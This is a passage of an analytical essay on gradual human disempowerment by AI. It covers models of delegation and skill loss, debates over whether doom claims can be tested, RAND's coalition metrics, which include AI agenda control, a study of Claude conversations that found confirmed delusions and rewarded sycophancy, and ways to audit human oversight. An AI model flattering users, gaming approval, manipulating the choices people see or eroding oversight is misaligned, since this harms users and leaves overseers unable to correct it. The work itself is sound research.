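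The simulations produce three patterns. In the first, companies prepare and then expand their use of AI safely. In the second, restrictions create a backlog of requests at the centre, which slows learning and reduces the benefits of AI. In the third, companies use AI heavily but benefit little. Benefits often peak at an intermediate level of delegation, and too much preparation delays useful applications.

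The restrictions counteract the spread of delegation, the kind of feedback that Jedlička found missing from the gradual scenarios. They don't guarantee a good result, since a company can get stuck with too many controls or too much careless delegation. But the danger here is a lasting loss of value for the company, and the paper doesn't identify a level of delegation beyond which managers can no longer intervene.

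A similar reaction could be added to Park and colleagues' model. Suppose people resist delegation more strongly as their skills decline, which subtracts ρ(1 − H) from the bracket in the second equation. When capability is near 0 and delegation near 1, the pressure to delegate is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 = 0.95 for an AI at K = 0.9. Complete dependence would then be unstable if ρ were above 0.95, almost twice the value of γ or δ. With weaker resistance, people who are already dependent stay dependent. Such a term could not restore the capacity of Sahoo's institutions once it was gone, because a government that stopped delegating entirely would keep only the capacity it had left.

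## Whether the models make the claims testable

Resistance was easy to add to Park and colleagues' equations because anyone can see what the equations leave out. Informal accounts of slow decline are harder to correct this way, and some critics doubt they are testable at all.

### Two opposite complaints

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, published by the AI company Mechanize in November 2025, Barnett and colleagues respond to a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares predict that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. They ask only that a theory about what training does to AI systems also make predictions about systems that exist today, and don't demand a hostile superintelligence as proof. They argue that Yudkowsky and Soares count misbehaviour as support for their theory but dismiss good behaviour as an effect of training. They compare this to suspecting that a colleague who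 brings homemade cookies to work wants to poison the office. One reader replied that some dangers may appear only in very capable systems. That may be true, but it doesn't give anyone a way to check for those dangers in time.

Only part of this criticism applies to gradual failure. Barnett and colleagues accept that flattery and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the intended task) are plausible future risks, because current systems already show both. These are proxy failures, so the disagreement is about whether people can keep correcting them. Barnett and colleagues expect people can. Cars and planes became safer through successive versions, and developers made language models far easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by noticing problems and patching them.

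They also reject a sharp line between AI that is too weak to do harm and AI that is too strong to stop. They point out that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but can't take over the world. They see a long middle period like this as an opportunity to fix mistakes. Christiano and Kulveit also expect a long middle period, but they think mistakes become harder to fix during it. People could observe whether that happens.

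Jedlička makes nearly the opposite complaint, that the gradual scenarios are too definite because they describe one smooth path where history suggests many. Workers have resisted new technology, as when English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and when American screenwriters demanded rules on AI in their 2023 strike. Single decisions also matter, such as the 1846 act of Parliament that settled a dispute over the width of British railway tracks and had lasting effects on the industry. Jedlička expects AI to spread at different speeds in the United States, China and the European Union, whose institutions differ.

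Jedlička adds that a forecast can change what it predicts. A rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail, because customers withdraw their money. A warning about AI could instead prevent the outcome it predicts, if it alarms enough people. He uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which such anticipation redirects the development of AI.

His own account is no easier to test. He writes that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before a sudden revolt, so decades without one would not be evidence against his account. He admits that he hasn't yet specified when each of his mechanisms becomes decisive.

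Modelers can address some of these complaints. They can state what would happen at a given level of delegation, include a term for resistance, and use different values for different countries. They can also make a forecast conditional on nobody intervening, so that a successful intervention doesn't refute it. But they can't use the model to show that its terms describe real people, that future systems will resemble present ones, or that no parliament will pass an unexpected law.

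### Refuting a model and fitting a curve

Events can refute the claim that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem describes a particular company, but not the theorem itself. Similarly, a surveyor who finds that a large triangle doesn't obey Pythagoras's theorem concludes that the ground isn't flat, not that the theorem is false.

Suppose a video platform has maximized viewing time for ten years, and its content is as diverse as ever. Perhaps diversity attracts viewers, or the platform didn't optimize very hard, or someone adjusted the target along the way. Ten years may also be too short, since the theorem doesn't specify when diversity should fall. The observation alone can't show which explanation is right. If defenders of the theorem choose one only after seeing the result, no result can count against the theorem. To test it, they have to check whether its assumptions hold and then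 predict what will happen to diversity.

A simulation with adjustable parameters can match almost any history. Suppose a government department tests its staff every year without letting them use AI, and the average score falls from 100 to 96 and then to about 92.5, with a measurement error of one point either way. The table shows two models that fit these three scores. In the first, skill falls by 4% a year indefinitely. In the second, it falls towards a floor of 80, closing a fifth of the remaining gap each year.

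| Year | Skill falls by 4% a year | Skill levels off at 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 96 | 96 |
| 2 | 92.2 | 92.8 |
| 5 | 81.5 | 86.6 |
| 10 | 66.5 | 82.1 |
| 20 | 44.2 | 80.2 |

The first three scores fit both a disaster and a modest loss. A modeller can tell the two apart by fixing the parameters after year 2 and waiting until year 5. Scores from another department that adopted AI earlier could provide the same test without the wait.

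Gao and colleagues' formula for best-of-n sampling passed a test of this kind by predicting results far beyond the data they had used to choose it. The models of delegation haven't passed one. Park and colleagues, for instance, judged their model by the same school scores they had fitted it to.

### Which assumptions someone could measure

The results in the earlier sections depend mainly on six assumptions, and some are much easier to check than others. One of the easiest is that attributes compete for a limited resource, because an experimenter can reward higher measured output and see what happens to the unmeasured attributes. Hong and colleagues did this in Chinese factories. A company could do it with a recommendation system by giving advertising revenue more weight for a random half of its users and comparing the diversity of what each half sees. But the answer in one case may not apply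 to others. Bonuses in India improved marks even in subjects that carried no bonus, and some language models trained to win votes on Reddit became less toxic.

Lower bounds are much harder to measure. The lowest level of public trust on record shows that trust can fall that far, but not that it can't fall further. Laws sometimes set a minimum, such as the number of hours for a school subject, but only for what legislators thought to list. People would learn the lower bound for most of what they value only after the damage was done.

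Researchers can check from records whether a proxy stays fixed, and many proxies don't. In the United States, the No Child Left Behind Act judged schools by test scores, but between 2012 and 2015 policy shifted towards a successor that put less pressure on schools. The essay *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* cites the education researcher Thomas Kane, who dates the start of a long decline in pupils' progress to this change. If he is right, reducing the pressure to meet a flawed proxy can also do harm. But researchers measure progress largely with tests, so they can't tell from the decline whether anything the tests omit improved over the same period.

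To find out whether people correct targets too slowly, researchers would have to measure how fast people respond and how fast the harm grows. The response time is often on record. OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of ChatGPT within days, whereas warnings about low statistical power went unheeded for decades. How fast the harm grows depends on how much people value what they are losing, which is usually unknown.

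Heavy-tailed errors are hard to detect because measuring an error requires knowing the true value, and because the important cases are rare. Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 random texts, but a sample of that size gives little information about answers rarer than one in 30,000. Gao and colleagues picked the best of 60,000 answers, which already selects for answers rarer than that.

Researchers can measure skill loss directly by taking the AI away and testing people, as the colonoscopy studies did, but modellers still have to convert the measured rates correctly. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* supports its 9% yearly loss from disuse partly by citing research that it says found losses of 10 to 20% a month. Capacity would take more than seven years to halve at the yearly rate, but only three to seven months at the monthly rates. A forecast of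 when people will lose the ability to take decisions back is of little use while the evidence allows such a wide range.

No published study appears to have measured all six for a single institution. Until one does, a critic can accept every theorem and still reasonably doubt that any describes a real government or company.

### Counting who can decide

Moon and Boudreaux (2026) avoid most of these assumptions by measuring who has the power to decide. Their RAND report, *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a question by agreeing, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if removing any one member would end that power. Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics: how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal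 ones are, and who belongs to them.

Suppose five people decide by majority vote. Any three of them form a minimal coalition, so there are 10 such coalitions, all human. If four AI systems also each get a vote, a majority is five of nine, and there are 126 minimal coalitions.

| People in the coalition | AI systems in the coalition | Number of minimal coalitions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 20 |
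| 3 | 2 | 60 |
| 2 | 3 | 40 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 |

Only one of the 126 is entirely human. Previously, three people who agreed could decide anything, but now they also need two AI votes. The four AI systems need only one person to join them.

This is an example of what Moon and Boudreaux call AI enfranchisement, one of three ways AI can reduce human agency. Another is human disenfranchisement, in which fewer people take part. If the original committee shrinks from five people to three, its minimal coalitions fall from 10 to 3 and have only two members each. The coalitions are still entirely human, so someone who looked only at their composition would miss the change.

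The remaining way is agenda control, in which an AI has no vote but shapes the choices people face. Suppose the five people choose between plans A, B and C by voting on two plans at a time. Two people rank them A, B, C, another two rank them B, C, A, and the last ranks them C, A, B. By majority vote, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. If everyone votes for the plan they prefer in each round, an AI that sets the order of voting can make any plan win. A wins if the first vote is between B and C, C wins if it is between A and B, and B wins if it is between C and A.

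People cast every vote in this example, and the committee keeps its 10 human coalitions. An AI can also leave a plan off the list. In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control the subtlest of the three because people don't know about options they never see. To detect it, an auditor would have to examine who chose the options and which ones they excluded, as well as who voted.

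The model has a terminal state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. An AI system that decides everything by itself would be such a coalition. Taken literally, the definition also fits a human dictator, or a council that acts only when all its members agree. The terminal state therefore indicates human disempowerment only when combined with the metric for who belongs to the coalition.

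Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to leave a terminal state controlled by AI. The AI systems would have to agree to give up power, people might no longer have the necessary skills, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly. These reasons are plausible, but they don't follow from counting coalitions, since someone could quickly restore the committee's 10 human coalitions by rewriting its rules.

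The model measures a shift in power without explaining it. It doesn't include competition between firms or pressure to save effort, so it can't predict whether the committee will give AI systems votes. It also doesn't show how the systems will use their votes, and its count of 1 in 126 is the same in two different cases. If the four systems always vote with the majority of the people, every decision stays the same as before. If they are copies of one model and always vote together, they lose only when all five people oppose them, which happens one time in 32 if people vote at random.

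Even so, the metrics can help people write better rules. Moon and Boudreaux suggest minimum levels of human participation in areas such as warfare and critical infrastructure. If the mixed committee also required a majority of its human members, the 45 coalitions with only one or two people would no longer be decisive. But many real decisions involve no formal vote. When a bank employee approves whatever loans an AI recommends, an auditor has to judge whether the recommendation counts as a vote.

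### Signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for loss of agency among real users by analysing 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain were at Anthropic, which makes Claude, when they wrote the paper. The paper counts people as disempowered to the extent that they hold false beliefs about reality, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their values. For example, someone who cares about a forest might let an AI write their comment on a plan to clear it, and the comment might not express what they think.

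Transcripts rarely show what people truly value, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They used a language model to rate each relevant conversation from "none" to "severe". A conversation could be rated severe if Claude confirmed a delusion, or if the user left moral judgments or many personal decisions to Claude.

The most common severe problem, potential distortion of beliefs, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. A chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was concentrated in personal matters, appearing in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

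Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In 0.018%, users had acted in a way they appeared to regret, often by sending a message Claude had written. These figures are probably too low, because many people would never return to tell the chatbot what happened, and the researchers couldn't follow anyone from one conversation to the next.

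They report that over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human rating. This is a loose standard on a four-level scale, since a program that rated every conversation "mild" would fail it only on conversations a person had rated severe. The figures are better for showing where problems occur than for estimating exactly how common they are.

The trend matters more than the level for a claim about gradual decline. Anthropic keeps user-rated conversations longer than others, so Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 of these from late 2024 to late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose, though it stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift in what people talked about can't fully explain the trend. The rise could still reflect people becoming more willing to confide in Claude, or complaints about simple mistakes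 making up less of the sample as Claude made fewer of them.

The same data allow a rare test of the theory of proxies, because user approval is measurable and developers use it in training. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of positive ratings than average, as did conversations in which users had already adopted false beliefs. The share was lower than average only when users had made judgments or taken actions against their own values, which they often regretted. Training on approval could therefore reward some of the harm.

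Sharma and colleagues tested this with a preference model (a type of reward model) that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to provoke disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and selected the ones the preference model scored highest. If the proxy ignored users' independence and conflicted with it, stronger selection should have made disempowering answers more common, but their share hardly changed.

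This is a mild test, because choosing among 32 answers applies little optimization pressure and training for honesty may protect part of what matters. But the prediction could have succeeded and didn't, so this is the kind of test Barnett and colleagues ask for.

The study concerns individuals, whereas Kulveit and colleagues write about institutions. Sharma and colleagues connect the two by suggesting that teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone, even if the teams' output no longer reflects what their human members value. Important work could then drift away from human values before AI replaced anyone. The conversations provide no evidence on whether this is happening.

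### Adoption and loss of control

Broader measures may record only how much people use AI. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* gives the example of programmers who let AI write all their code. They may have lost control of their work, or they may simply be getting more done. The same problem affects the website *Tracking AI Influence*, which gathers indicators of AI's role in the economy, culture and government, and AI's share of gross domestic product, which Kulveit and colleagues proposed tracking.

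Kulveit and colleagues made it a research priority to distinguish helpful uses of AI from harmful displacement of people. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) finds that even research on military AI still needs a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment.

Researchers differ on what counts as a loss. For Sharma and colleagues, a sailor who forgets how to navigate by the stars after getting GPS isn't disempowered, because losing that skill doesn't affect the sailor's ability to understand the world and act on their values. In Park and colleagues' model, the same change would be a fall in human capability. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people might keep control of what they care about without directly controlling AI systems.

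A measure of human oversight can mislead. RAND's interview suggests tracking how often people override an AI's recommendations. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 recommendations in each of two offices. In the first, 20 are wrong, and attentive staff reject 18 of them. In the second, 200 are wrong, and staff who rarely check also reject 18 of them. Both offices have an override rate of 1.8%, but the first misses two errors and the second misses 182.

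*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* proposes sending reviewers deliberate errors to see whether they notice them. With 50 planted errors, the first office should catch about 45 and the second four or five. One commenter objected that such tests mainly cover mistakes the testers expect. The tests also miss cases where staff notice a mistake but do nothing because they fear liability.

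A better measure would compare what people achieve with AI to what they could achieve without it. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) defines an index of this kind:

disempowerment = value attainable alone − expected value attained with the adviser.

If someone could secure 60 units of value alone and gets 75 with an AI adviser, the index is −15, so the adviser has empowered them. If they come to depend on the adviser and later attain only 50, the index is +10. Both values are judged by what the person wanted at the start, and the paper leaves out the possibility that the adviser changes what they want. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without an adviser, but a randomized trial could estimate the average difference if researchers could measure what the participants value.

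A measure of people's present influence can't show that a loss of influence is permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes human agency on a scale from 0 to 1 but treats disempowerment as permanent only if people also have no realistic way to restore their influence. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organizations assess whether they could return decisions to people. A hospital or ministry could do this by working without AI for a week and recording which tasks fail. If it can't get through the week, it depends on AI in a way that would not show up in ordinary performance figures.

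Any long-term measure also needs a baseline from before AI. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* disputes Kulveit and colleagues' assumption that institutions currently serve people fairly well. It cites a study of 1,779 US policy questions from 1981 to 2002, in which the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page found that most citizens generally lost when they disagreed with economic elites or organized interests. Repeating the study could show whether public influence has fallen since then. But AI can't have caused a weakness that existed by 2002, and a later fall could continue an older trend.

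Comparisons between countries could help separate the effect of AI from such trends, but not if the index used already assumes the result. *AI-amplified democratic backsliding* combines countries' AI capability and indicators of democracy into an index. The index penalizes authoritarian states more than democracies with the same AI capability, so it can't test whether AI is more dangerous under authoritarian rule. It also ignores missing indicators, so a government could improve its score by not publishing an unfavourable figure.

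A fairer comparison would record how long institutions take to correct harmful targets, starting before they delegate much to AI. Jedlička expects adoption to be uneven, so institutions that delegate more could be compared with those that delegate less. If delays grew mainly where delegation grew, but not at similar institutions that delegated less, that would support Christiano's claim that correction gradually stops working. If delays shrank as AI helped people find and fix mistakes, that would favour Barnett and colleagues' view.
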